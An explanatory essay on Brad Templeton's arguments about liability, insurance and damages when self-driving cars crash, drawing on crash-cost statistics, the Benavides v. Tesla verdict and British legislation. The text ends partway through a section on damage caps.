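# Brad Templeton on liability and insurance when self-driving cars crash

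## How crash costs are paid today, and why Templeton thinks "who is liable?" matters less than people suppose

When a self-driving car crashes, the law has to settle who must pay for the harm, a duty called liability. American law and car insurance both start from a human driver who made a mistake. Without one, several parties might have to pay, including the company that made the driving system, the company that runs the car as a taxi, the owner and the passenger.

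Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about self-driving cars, thinks people worry too much about who is liable when one crashes. According to *Brad Templeton*, a biography on the robotics news site Robohub, he founded the online newspaper publisher ClariNet, chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an internet civil-liberties group, from 2000 to 2010, and worked on Google's self-driving car team for two years. He has also advised Starship, which makes delivery robots, and Quanergy, which works on lidar (laser sensing), according to the Foresight Institute's profile, *Brad Templeton*. He calls a self-driving car a "robocar". He set out his views on crashes at length in *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident*, an undated web page that he seems to have written around 2013 and revised later. There he warns that he is not a lawyer and that, although he has consulted for teams building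 robocars, he has never had access to their plans for handling accidents. His clients' industry has an interest in keeping its legal bills small, which may influence his concern about large ones.

### Where the money goes after a crash

A driver who looks down to adjust the radio and runs into the braking car ahead is negligent, meaning that he failed to take reasonable care. Negligence includes failing to prevent a harm one should have foreseen. The driver he hit can therefore claim compensatory damages, which is money to cover losses such as car repairs, medical bills and missed wages. Insurance lawyers Buchanan and Myers (2023) explain in *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* that crash victims in most states seek compensation this way, from the careless driver.

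In practice, a careless driver pays little of the cost of a crash himself. Nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, so the victim's claim goes to his insurer, which usually settles without a trial. The insurer pays the claim from the premiums of all its policyholders. His own premium may go up, because insurers consider accident history. He needs separate collision insurance, which not everybody has, to cover repairs to his own car.

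Defect claims work differently. If the brakes fail on a new car and it hits someone, the injured person can sue the carmaker under strict product liability, which requires a manufacturer to pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody at the company was careless. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. If an insurer has already paid the victim, it can try to recover the money from the carmaker, which is called subrogation. A jury that finds serious misconduct can also award punitive damages beyond compensation, to punish the company and deter others. Templeton says the plaintiff's lawyer has to make the jury truly angry to win them.

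Few crashes lead to a defect claim against the manufacturer, because driver error causes most of them. Buchanan and Myers cite a federal estimate that it accounts for 94 percent of accidents.

Large carmakers pay much of this cost from their own reserves instead of buying insurance, a practice known as self-insurance. In *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual report for 2025, Ford says that most of its legal matters arise from alleged product defects, and that it sets money aside for them based on its long experience with similar cases. In its report for the same year, General Motors says it expects to cover judgments for actual damages from its reserves and, where applicable, excess liability insurance, which pays only above a set amount. Defect claims are a running cost of making cars for companies of this size, and Templeton assumes that buyers pay it in the price of the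 car.

### The argument that car buyers pay in the end

In January 2012, Templeton wrote a blog post, *SCU conference on legal issues of robocars*, about a conference that the Santa Clara University Law Review had just held. He wrote that when robocars came up in online discussions, people's first question was often who would be liable in a crash. He thought this was "a largely unimportant question", partly because lawyers would name the vendor, the company that makes the driving system, as a defendant in any early lawsuit, even without obvious grounds. A vendor would therefore have to plan for liability whatever the rule turned out to be.

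His other reason is economic, and he develops it in *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When a driver is liable, the insurer pays and recovers the money from policyholders through their premiums.
2. When a carmaker is liable, the carmaker or its insurer pays and recovers the money from buyers through the price of cars.
3. The people who pay premiums and the people who buy cars are largely the same people.
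4. So a rule that moves liability from drivers to carmakers changes the route the money takes, and leaves the same group paying.

Templeton says the people who pay for crashes are "always the same people in the end", namely the buyers. He also thinks the amount is predictable, because drivers, insurers and courts work out the cost of car accidents hundreds of thousands of times a day. He thinks the market should be able to arrange exactly how buyers pay.

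The companies still have reasons to fight over liability, since none of them wants the money to flow through it. Templeton added in *Volvo says it will accept "full liability" when its cars are operating* (Robohub, 2015) that the party who pays also controls the legal strategy, with its burdens and benefits. But he thinks these disputes among intermediaries matter little to society. He points to New Zealand, where state-run insurance pays for crash injuries and nobody has to sue a driver over them. He does worry that a crash may cost far more because a robot caused it, which would raise the bill for everyone, regardless of which company paid the claim.

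Federal figures give him a good deal of support. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, put the economic cost of American crashes in 2019 at $340 billion. They wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and they traced who paid:

| Who paid | Billions of dollars | Share |
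|---|---|---|
| Private insurers (car, health and other) | 182 | 53.7% |
| Crash victims themselves | 79 | 23.3% |
| Others, such as employers and drivers stuck in traffic | 49 | 14.3% |
| Government | 30 | 8.7% |

Blincoe and colleagues then warn against making too much of the division, because "ultimately, it is individuals who pay for these costs", whether in premiums, taxes, medical charges or cash. Templeton makes a similar point, but about car buyers rather than the public at large. The insurers in the table include health insurers, and neither their customers nor the taxpayers who fund the government's share necessarily own a car. NHTSA's summary of the study, *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*, estimates that people not directly involved in a crash pay roughly three-quarters of the cost. Templeton is right that the cost is widely shared, but he leaves out the people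 who pay without buying a car.

The remaining quarter is harder for Templeton's argument to account for, because it stays with the people in the crash and isn't spread through premiums or car prices. By the same estimates, victims absorb 28 percent of the property damage, 31 percent of the lost earnings and two-thirds of the lost work around the house. The $340 billion also covers only economic costs. Including a valuation of lost quality of life brings the total for 2019 to nearly $1.4 trillion. That additional trillion falls first on the injured and the bereaved, and damages can make up for some of it only where there is somebody to claim from.

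### Drivers who cannot pay

The driver at fault often has no insurance, or too little to cover the damage. The Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025) reports that 15.4 percent of American drivers had no liability insurance in 2023, although 49 states and the District of Columbia require it. The rate ran from 5.7 percent in Maine to 28.2 percent in Mississippi. The share of drivers with either no cover or too little was 33.4 percent, ten percentage points higher than in 2017. Insurers support the council and have an interest in selling cover against this risk, but the figures suggest that an insurance company does not always pay.

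Uninsured motorist cover, which people buy from their own insurer, pays when the driver at fault has no policy or flees the scene. Underinsured motorist cover pays the part of the loss that exceeds the other driver's policy. Policyholders then bear these losses, as Templeton's argument requires, although they are paying on behalf of other drivers, some of whom paid no premiums. A victim without such cover must rely on health insurance, public programs or savings.

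Who is liable matters a great deal to that victim. She may get nothing if the car that hit her belonged to an uninsured driver, but she can recover her losses if a solvent vendor is liable for the same crash. The injury is no worse in the second case, but she bears less of its cost because the vendor's customers share it through the price of cars.

### Crashes with nobody to sue

Templeton himself points out that the same problem arises on a larger scale with single-car crashes. When a tired driver runs off the road and hits a tree, his liability insurance may pay for the tree, and his collision insurance, if he has any, may pay for the car. He cannot sue himself for his injuries, and if he dies, often no money changes hands. If he is instead riding in a robocar, where he may be allowed to sleep, and the software makes the mistake, he or his family can sue the vendor over a defective product.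 Drivers already sue carmakers over defects, but Templeton thinks the number of such claims could rise significantly.

The crashes in question are a large part of the problem. In the figures of Blincoe and colleagues, single-vehicle crashes accounted for $98 billion of the economic cost in 2019, or 28.7 percent, and for 54.7 percent of the deaths. (These probably include cars that struck pedestrians or cyclists, since only one motor vehicle is involved, and those victims can already sue the driver.)

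As a rough calculation, suppose that none of the cost of single-vehicle crashes leads to liability claims today, but that all of it would with robocars. If liability claims now cover the other 71 percent of crash costs, a vendor whose cars crashed exactly as humans do would face a liability bill about 40 percent higher than human drivers' insurers face now. The vendor would have to cut crash costs by about 29 percent to bring the bill back down to that level. This calculation overstates the increase in some ways, because pedestrians can already claim and nobody sues for the cost of a traffic jam. But it also leaves out drivers who injure themselves when they cause two-car collisions, who could claim if they were robocar passengers instead.

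Templeton accepts that robocars must lower the total cost of accidents, including what the vendor owes to the occupants of its own cars. He writes that it is not enough for them to have fewer accidents than people do.

The answer to "who is liable?" decides whether one household bears a loss or all car buyers share it, so it changes more than the route the money takes. Templeton can reply that the loss was there all along, and that the families who bore it were car buyers too. That is fair for car buyers as a group, but a family that loses someone in a crash with a tree suffers far more than a buyer who pays slightly more for a car. Liability also affects whether the car sells, because a buyer who never counted the risk of her own mistakes as a cost will see the vendor's liability for the software's mistakes in the price.

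### People who buy no car

The argument that the same people pay in the end fits pedestrians and cyclists worst. Someone who owns no car and is hit by an insured driver receives money from a pool he never paid into. He also pays for other people's crashes. Government spending on crashes added $230 to each household's taxes in 2019, whether or not it owned a car, and Blincoe and colleagues put the cost of the resulting congestion, which all travelers share, at another $36 billion. Safer cars would help him even if he never bought one, but a rule that limited damages to keep robocars affordable would reduce the compensation he could receive without giving him a cheaper car.

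Robotaxi passengers are less of a problem. They may never buy a car, but they pay for rides, and Templeton writes in his Robohub column that crash costs go into "the cost of the ride or the car".

Even among car buyers, the way crash costs are collected can change how much each person pays. A careful driver with a clean record may pay a low premium today. If the cost of crashes moved into the sticker price, she would pay as much as the worst driver who bought the same model, or someone who drove it five times as far. Templeton answered a version of this worry in the comments under his 2012 post. He wrote that the uneven distribution of risk does not matter because sorting that out is what the insurance industry is for, and he predicted that the more complete robocars would come with insurance. That seems right but incomplete, because the pricing still has to be designed with some care. A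 carmaker in a competitive market may also be unable to pass on the whole cost, in which case its shareholders pay part of it.

### What it costs to move the money

The argument also assumes that the route to payment costs little or nothing. In 2019 insurance administration cost $29.5 billion and legal work another $16.7 billion, together almost 14 percent of the whole economic cost of crashes. A route that required more legal work would cost more. The Travelers Institute, a unit of the car insurer Travelers, made this objection in a 2021 paper that Buchanan and Myers summarize. It argued that if victims had only product liability to rely on, they would face long and complicated litigation even over fender benders, and most would find it too expensive to be worth pursuing. Travelers has a business interest in the question, but the objection is sound, because proving a defect in software is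 harder than proving that someone ran a red light.

Templeton had already conceded in 2012 that arguing over fault could be expensive for both sides, but he expects two things to keep those costs down. Robocars record their surroundings in detail, so there should be little dispute about which car was where it shouldn't have been. He also expects a vendor whose car was in the wrong to offer a reasonable settlement quickly, because a trial would cost more and probably end at a similar figure. If vendors do this, a driver with a dented door will hardly care whether an insurer or a software company pays her. But she probably won't have a lawyer, so who pays will matter a great deal to her if vendors contest small claims.

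## Who should be liable: the vendor, the fleet operator, the owner or the passenger

Even if car buyers as a group pay for crashes in the end, an injured person has to claim against somebody in particular. Templeton predicted that in the early years "everybody will get sued", with several defendants in every case.

In *When your driverless car crashes, who will be responsible?* (Stanford CIS), Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specializes in automated driving, distinguishes criminal liability, liability for traffic tickets, and civil liability for damages. He adds that several parties can be liable at once in any of these ways. In *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident*, Templeton considers who might bear civil liability and gives arguments for each candidate. Tickets also affect his view of several of them.

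### The person in the driver's seat

Templeton first considers holding the person in the driver's seat and her insurer liable. Drivers and their insurers pay today, so everybody understands the system. A court may also award less against an individual than against a rich company. The law always holds a person or corporation responsible, not a machine. This person pressed the button knowing that the system might fail. She probably accepted warnings before using it, and may have signed a contract. The case against her is stronger if she changed how the car drove, such as by setting too high a speed.

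Most of these reasons concern convenience or cost, and only the last involves her making a driving decision. Templeton doubts that she could easily take on liability for someone else's negligence by contract. Such a contract also would not bind an injured pedestrian who never agreed to it. Pressing the button is a weak reason to blame her if the vendor sold her the car so that she could press it.

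The arguments fit better with an intermediate kind of car, whose driver may read or watch a film but still has to make decisions in places such as construction zones. She may also have to drive manually to and from the area where the software works. Templeton expects the driver to keep some liability, and he expects carmakers to shift as much as they can onto her insurer.

### Tickets and license points

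If a vendor's software breaks a traffic law, the vendor can pay the fine, which Templeton considers a minor cost. License points are harder to transfer to the vendor, because under the laws he describes a human has to receive them, probably the person who activated the system. Some states had already defined that person as the "driver" in their traffic codes, although this did not necessarily determine who would pay damages.

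Templeton worries that people will avoid a car that could make them lose their license for something they did not do. Drivers who already have many points would have the most to fear, though he thinks they are the ones who most need the technology. Under the same definition, a drunk person who told the car to take him home would legally be driving drunk. Templeton thinks this makes some sense while a human may still have to take over, but once the car never needs a human, he wants drunk people to use it whenever they can.

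Templeton also thinks tickets lose much of their purpose when software drives. Millions of people decide separately whether to speed, so the law has to deter each of them. A vendor that gets a deserved ticket will want to fix the fault in every car it has sold, and its competitors will check their own systems, so he concludes that robocars as a group will never get the same ticket twice.

That seems too optimistic. He acknowledges the objection that engineers may remove one error without finding its root cause, and his blog, *Brad Ideas* (2026), describes what looks like an example. California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the robotaxi company Waymo off the state's freeways after three of its cars entered an active construction zone. Waymo had already withdrawn from freeways voluntarily in May after similar incidents, then returned. But the order suggests an answer to the problem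 of points, because the department restricted the company's permission to drive and no passenger's license was at stake.

### The vendor

The company that makes the driving system has the most control over what causes a crash. It designs, tests and updates the software, and nobody else is in a good position to judge whether an update is safe. The vendor is probably responsible for any defect in the software, and its warnings are unlikely to have mentioned that particular defect. Templeton adds that drivers will be wary of trusting a car if they can lose their licenses over its actions. His main reservation is that plaintiffs like to sue whoever has the most money, which he considers good for them but bad for the industry and society.

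Smith reaches a similar view from existing law. He told Fortune (2020) that companies are responsible for their employees' actions and for the quality of their products, a principle he calls vicarious liability. If a wheel fell off, a laser sensor failed or the system had a stop sign coded wrongly, the manufacturer would probably be liable. He expects subtler failures of judgment to be harder. If a robocar merges into a gap that a careful human might also have chosen, a court has to decide how well the software should have driven.

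Templeton would hold the vendor liable only when the car's hardware or software is responsible for the crash, for example because the car left its right-of-way. A human driver who runs a red light and hits a robocar would still be liable, as he is today.

### The robotaxi firm, its passengers and its suppliers

A passenger who summons a robotaxi has even less influence over the driving than an owner. Templeton accepts that she technically activated the car, since no other human was involved, but he questions whether it is meaningful to give her license points for ordering a ride. He finds this clearest when an empty car crashes on its way to pick her up, because she has only requested a trip on her phone.

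The firm that runs the taxis is a much better candidate. It can examine the system more carefully than any private buyer could, then negotiate a detailed contract with the vendor about who pays for what. Templeton thinks it will have more money than an individual but less than a vendor. An injured person could claim from the taxi company, which would recover the money from the vendor if their contract allowed it. The company might also be at fault itself, for example by sending out a car with dirty sensors. When one company makes the system and runs the taxis, as Waymo does, the distinction between vendor and operator disappears. The transport newsletter Changing Lanes favors the simple rule stated in the title of its article *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*.

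Makers of sensors, computers and other components may also face claims. Templeton sees little new in this, because complicated products already have many suppliers and courts have long experience of settling their disputes. A paper from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that a company that sold an ordinary car should not be liable for defects in an automation system that another firm made and somebody installed later. This agrees with Templeton's reasoning about control, since the carmaker did not control how that system drove.

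### How Templeton's answer became firmer

In January 2012, in the comments under *SCU conference on legal issues of robocars*, Templeton wrote that liability would sometimes fall on the driver or owner and sometimes on the vendor, and that people would often argue about which. He does not single out one party in his lists in *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident* either.

In October 2015, Volvo had just announced that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Brad Templeton wrote in his Robohub column that the long-term answer "has always been obvious" and that the vendor, or a proxy such as a taxi fleet operator, would be liable. In June 2016, in *An alternative to specific regulations for robocars* (Robohub, 2016), he wrote that the vendor would be liable "by default" and that "it could never be any other way". He noted that Volvo, Mercedes and Google had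 already accepted this. The 2016 column is his firmest dated statement on liability.

The answer was less obvious in Templeton's earlier writing, but the two positions are compatible because many parties can be sued even if only one ends up paying. In 2012 he was also writing about cars in which a human and a computer shared the driving.

Companies took a long time to say they would accept liability. Templeton blames their lawyers, who tell clients never to admit liability in advance because the admission can only hurt them later. He thinks this advice ignores customers, few of whom will buy a car, or even ride in one, if its maker's bug can leave them with the bill, points on their license or a criminal charge. In 2016 he asked whether anyone would want to take an Uber if they had to pay for a crash they did nothing to cause.

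In 2015 Templeton considered a system in which the passenger is liable but fully insured, and the law no longer exposes her to license points or criminal charges. He accepted that it could work for a while but called it "silly". Lawyers for the injured would still sue the vendor, hoping to win larger damages by proving negligence or fraud. The passenger's promise to cover the vendor's losses would not stop them. In some cases the vendor would spend more on lawyers than the crash had cost, even if it was never directly liable.

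This explains well why an American vendor cannot stay out of court, but the claim that it "could never be any other way" is too strong. A legislature can restrict such lawsuits, and New Zealand, which Templeton admires, has replaced them with state insurance. German law has long made the keeper of a car liable for injuries from its operation without proof of fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays.

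Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, reports that private buyers of the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pay $29,990 plus a mandatory $299 a month and must obtain their own insurance, even though Tesla's software does all the driving. It is unclear how Tesla and the owner would divide liability after a crash.

By Templeton's reasoning, the owner is a very poor candidate for liability. Tesla decides where the car may operate and can disable it remotely. The subscription includes routine maintenance and tires, so an owner might have little to do with a crash caused by a worn tire. Requiring the owner to buy insurance does not by itself make her liable, and a court might well hold Tesla responsible whatever the contract says. But Templeton expected every vendor to follow Volvo's example eventually, and the terms Muller describes contain no clear promise like Volvo's.

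### Driver assistance and the Benavides verdict

Driver assistance is a harder case, because the human is still supposed to be driving. Templeton predicted that if a distracted driver crashed such a car, the blame would probably fall "squarely on the driver" who had ignored the warnings. He also expected the other side to argue that drivers who text without consequences will text more, because the car gives them a false sense of security. He foresaw disputes over whether the warnings were enough and whether cars should have to monitor the driver's attention. He wrote that some vendors were already considering systems that watched the driver's face or eyes, but that drivers would find them annoying.

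A jury in Miami considered a crash of this kind in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver assistance system, Autopilot, engaged. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), he dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. He hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured. Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

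In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that the judgment against Tesla was for over $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. If $42 million is Tesla's 33 percent share, the jury valued the victims' losses at nearly $130 million, and Tesla's judgment was almost three-quarters of those losses and the punitive damages combined. That is more than its third of the blame because the punitive damages were for Tesla alone.

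The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have designed Autopilot differently and given it a less misleading name. They pointed to three missing features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes:

- a restriction to suitable roads (geofencing), which would have kept Autopilot off where McGee crashed;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
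- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The Chamber, a business lobby, filed the brief with other trade groups in support of Tesla. It argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also warns that a car that brakes for objects beside the road may brake for phantom threats and be hit from behind.

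These are good arguments against requiring the third feature. They are weaker against the other two, which might have kept McGee from relying on Autopilot there or alerted him when he looked down. General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways since 2017, so both features were feasible. It is much harder to know whether either would have saved Benavides Leon.

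Templeton was right that a jury would mostly blame the driver, and right about what the lawyers would argue over, but he underestimated how much the vendor might still have to pay. His prediction may be more accurate when the injured person is the driver, as in most fatal Autopilot crashes. Marquette Law School points out that a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing from Tesla in most states. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's carelessness did not count against them.

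Few juries have decided such cases, because Tesla usually settles. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (2026), reports that the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and had let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go forward. Tesla can hardly rely on its warnings alone when it gives the system that name.

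Tesla could have settled *Benavides* too. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had offered to accept $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury later awarded. After the verdict, Tesla argued that a pretrial agreement limited its total bill to $172 million, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025). The plaintiffs read the agreement differently, and the judgment was for the full amount.

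In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), told the court that there was no legal basis for punishing Tesla when the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages punish a company for its own conduct, and a company can behave badly while causing less than half of a crash. One of the questions on appeal is whether Tesla behaved badly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the case as pending in its latest update, from July 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

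### What a vendor's pledge is worth

Promises like Volvo's apply only while the car is driving itself, so they would not have helped anyone in McGee's position. Volvo also risked little by making its promise in 2015, when it had no self-driving car on sale. Scientific American's *Who's Responsible When a Self-Driving Car Crashes?* called such promises a relatively safe bet, because computers were likely to be safer drivers than people. Part of its evidence was that automatic braking can reduce rear-end collisions by 40 percent. That figure is encouraging, but it concerns a system that helps a human driver, so it is weak evidence of how often a car will crash without one.

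Mercedes said that it would take responsibility for its Drive Pilot system while the system was driving. Drive Pilot, on sale in Germany from 2022, drove the car in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometers per hour (37 mph). The driver could look away from the road but had to take over when the car signaled. The promise did not cover a driver who neglected her remaining duties, or the many roads and speeds at which Drive Pilot would not work.

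Some of the hardest disputes would be over crashes in the seconds after the car asks the driver to take over. Templeton lists confusion over this handoff among the likely causes of robocar crashes, and says it is the main factor in aviation accidents in which automation plays a role. He expects people to blame partly the human and partly the design of the controls and the training. A general promise to accept responsibility "while the system is driving" does not establish when the system stopped driving.

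The Mercedes promise changes little for American consumers, even when nobody disputes the handoff. Anyone injured by a defect in the system can already sue the manufacturer under product liability law. Scientific American cites a 2014 Brookings study which found that existing law covers the shift from human to computer drivers. A promise would add more if the company agreed, in an enforceable contract, to pay without proof of a defect and to cover the driver's fines and legal costs. A statement to the press probably gives an injured pedestrian nothing to enforce, although it would embarrass a company that later tried to blame the person in the driver's seat.

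### Britain's rule that the insurer pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a car's insurer to pay anyone injured in a crash that the car causes while driving itself, if the government has approved the car as self-driving. The injured person does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the vendor.

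The rule also covers people inside the car, so a passenger whose robocar hits a tree can claim from the insurer without filing a product liability suit. But the insurer can pay less if the injured person was partly to blame, and it can refuse to pay a policyholder who made forbidden changes to the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

A second law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, deals with Templeton's worry about tickets. It protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and makes a company responsible to the regulator for the driving. The person must still take over when the car properly signals them to. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so this protection was not yet generally available in 2026. Insurers also had work to do, and that September William Balfry, a British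 insurance lawyer, was still asking *Are insurers ready for autonomous vehicle crashes?* (2026).

The British system resembles the one Templeton called silly, since the car's own insurance pays and the person using the car does not get points for the software's mistakes. It avoids much of his objection because an injured person has less reason to sue the vendor when the insurer pays her full compensation and English courts rarely award punitive damages. An American lawyer who could hope for another $200 million from a jury would still want to sue the vendor, so the same rule would probably keep fewer cases out of court in the United States. It would still help people with small claims, such as a driver with a dented door, who could have her car repaired while the insurer and the vendor argued about the software.

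## How the size of damages can encourage safety or block a safer technology

Whichever company pays for a crash, Templeton worries most about the size of the bill. In January 2012, in *SCU conference on legal issues of robocars*, he wrote that the big question was whether punitive damages would make a robocar crash cost significantly more than an ordinary one. His reasoning rests on one multiplication:

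liability cost per mile = crashes per mile × cost per crash

A vendor whose cars crash half as often as people do saves nothing if each crash costs twice as much. In *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident*, Templeton imagined robocars with a third of the crashes at 4 times the cost. Templeton, in *Regulating Robocar Safety* (2015), considered a 90 percent cut in crashes at 20 times the cost, and in 2018 he raised the multiple to 50. He puts the insured cost of human driving at about 6 cents a mile, which gives these results:

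| Crashes, compared with human drivers | Cost per crash | Total, compared with today | Cents per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | The same | 1 | 6 |
| One third | 4 times | 1.33 | 8 |
| One tenth | 20 times | 2 | 12 |
| One tenth | 50 times | 5 | 30 |

Templeton does not say where the multiples come from, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. The crash rate is easier to estimate now. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars were involved in 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. That is about a third as many crashes, so Waymo's average crash could cost roughly three times as much before the total cost exceeded today's. Changing Lanes reports Waymo's own figure of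 a 92 percent reduction in crashes with serious injuries, which would let each one cost about 12 times as much.

Templeton calls his first example an "overall loss", which is true of the liability bill but probably not of society as a whole. In another 2018 post, *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, he put the full social cost of human crashes at 29 cents a mile. Cutting crashes to a third would save about 19 cents of that. Even if lawyers and expert witnesses took all of the extra cost per crash, they would take 6 cents, leaving society well ahead. In the 50-times example, they would take more than 29 cents to prevent 26 cents of harm. Templeton still sees a problem in the milder examples because people may not buy a car that is expensive to insure, and society would then not save the 19 cents.

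### Why a robocar crash might cost more

Insurers settle most human crashes cheaply because they have seen thousands like them. If robocars never repeat a mistake, as Templeton expects, each crash will have a new cause, and each trial will have to investigate it without earlier cases to rely on. The plaintiff's lawyers will hire experts to examine the code and question the programmers under oath, looking for faults the company knew about and safety features it considered and dropped. In the comments under his December 2018 post, *Uber dares to return, Senate pushes law, and query about recharging scooters*, Templeton writes that nobody asks to look inside a human driver's brain to find out why he did not look left.

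The defendants will also be rich. Wealth can affect an award directly, since the judge in *Benavides v. Tesla* told the jury to consider Tesla's financial resources when setting punitive damages, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). (She also told them not to ruin the company.)

Templeton also worries that jurors are afraid of robots. He jokes that people would rather be killed by drunks than by robots. A jury might think it reckless to put two-ton robots on the road at all, whatever their safety record. Jurors will see the injured person in court, but they will know of the people the technology saved only as a statistic.

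Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 American trial judges a hypothetical crash in which either a person or software was driving. The judges assigned more responsibility to the software for the same crash. In a separate experiment, they awarded more compensation for the same injury when a self-driving car had caused it, even though the defendant was identical. This is striking because compensation is supposed to depend on the injury, and professional judges should be harder to sway than jurors. But the judges were reading about imaginary crashes and did not hear a vendor's lawyers explain its safety record, as they might in a real trial.

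Fear of robots could also make vendors pay for crashes that other people cause. Templeton warns that this cost could cancel out much of the saving from safer software, because robocars won't prevent many of those crashes. Marchant and Bazzi (2020) add in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that because a robocar can see and react better than a person, a lawyer can argue in almost any crash that it should have avoided the other driver's mistake. They conclude that vendors' total liability might rise even as crashes fall.

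Marchant and Bazzi give the example of Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who collided with a General Motors robocar in San Francisco in December 2017. The car had begun to change lanes and then moved back. The police blamed only Nilsson. He sued, and GM settled on terms that his lawyer said satisfied him. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that he would have sued if the collision had involved an ordinary car.

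A later case shows how large a settlement can be. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi run by GM's subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi dragged her 20 feet to the curb. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) puts her settlement at roughly $10 million. At 6 cents a mile, that would cover human drivers' insured crashes over about 167 million miles. Regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the crash, which gave it special reasons to pay, so the figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary robotaxi injury costs.

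### Sensor logs and early settlements

Templeton still expects the cars' recordings and quick, generous settlements to keep most cases cheap. The recordings should show within minutes who failed to yield, and the vendor can replay the data through its software to find the error, often within days. He thinks a vendor that wants to set a precedent will pick a crash with only property damage, so that the jury has no injured person to sympathize with. About four in five crashes cause only property damage.

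The recordings help only if the vendor keeps them and hands them over. There were suggestions at the *Benavides* trial that Tesla had deleted crash data, according to Marquette Law School.

Commenters on the December 2018 post thought Templeton was exaggerating the cost of trials. Richard Hershberger wrote that the parties to most car accident cases argue about damages, not fault. An anonymous commenter added that if the vendor admits negligence and a defect, the plaintiff has nothing left to prove about the software. A judge could then refuse to let her lawyers question the programmers, the trial would be about her injuries, and the jury might never learn that a computer was driving.

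Templeton agreed that vendors would admit fault, but said this would not stop "an eager plaintiff's lawyer from trying for more". He also argued that damages can depend on why the defect arose. The commenter answered that this is true of punitive damages, which an honest mistake does not justify.

The commenter seems to be right about ordinary crashes. Templeton's reply is stronger for a death or a terrible injury, where a lawyer has more reason to seek punitive damages and to ask what the company knew. Repeated faults make it easier to seek those damages. Changing Lanes reports that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 25 times in the 2025–26 school year, and kept doing so after Waymo changed the software in December 2025. If one of them had hit a child in January, Waymo would already have known about the fault, and the child's lawyers could have asked why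 its cars were still driving past schools.

A plaintiff may not need to find the error in the code, even when the vendor denies fault. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, points to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule of negligence law that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. He argues that detailed crash logs make this inference easier. Templeton thinks machine learning may shorten some trials. Engineers often cannot say exactly why a trained system failed to recognize an obstacle, which leaves less to argue about, but a lawyer can still argue that the vendor trained or tested the system badly.

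Templeton and the commenter also disagreed about settlements. Templeton wanted vendors to announce that they would make one generous offer and never raise it without new information. The commenter replied that injuries such as back pain are hard to value early, and that plaintiffs would soon learn to ask a generous company for more. Templeton cited Uber, whose test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018. Uber settled with her relatives within eleven days, according to Marchant and Bazzi's dates. But Templeton had heard that the offer was fairly low, so the case is better evidence for quick settlements than for generous ones.

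The commenter also argued that many serious injury cases now settle for the limit of the driver's insurance policy, whereas a large vendor can pay the whole loss. Settlements would therefore rise even if juries had no fear of robots and no case went to trial. Templeton did not respond to this point. Larger settlements would raise the cost per crash in his formula, but the extra money would go to injured people who cannot collect it today.

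### Caps, arbitration and no-fault insurance

If awards grow too large, Templeton suggests that legislatures could cap damages at about what a human driver's crash would cost. He cites American limits on liability for vaccines and civil aviation as precedents, and he admits that some plaintiffs would receive less. He also wants clearer standards of care, so that a developer can try a safety feature without fearing punishment for deciding not to use it.

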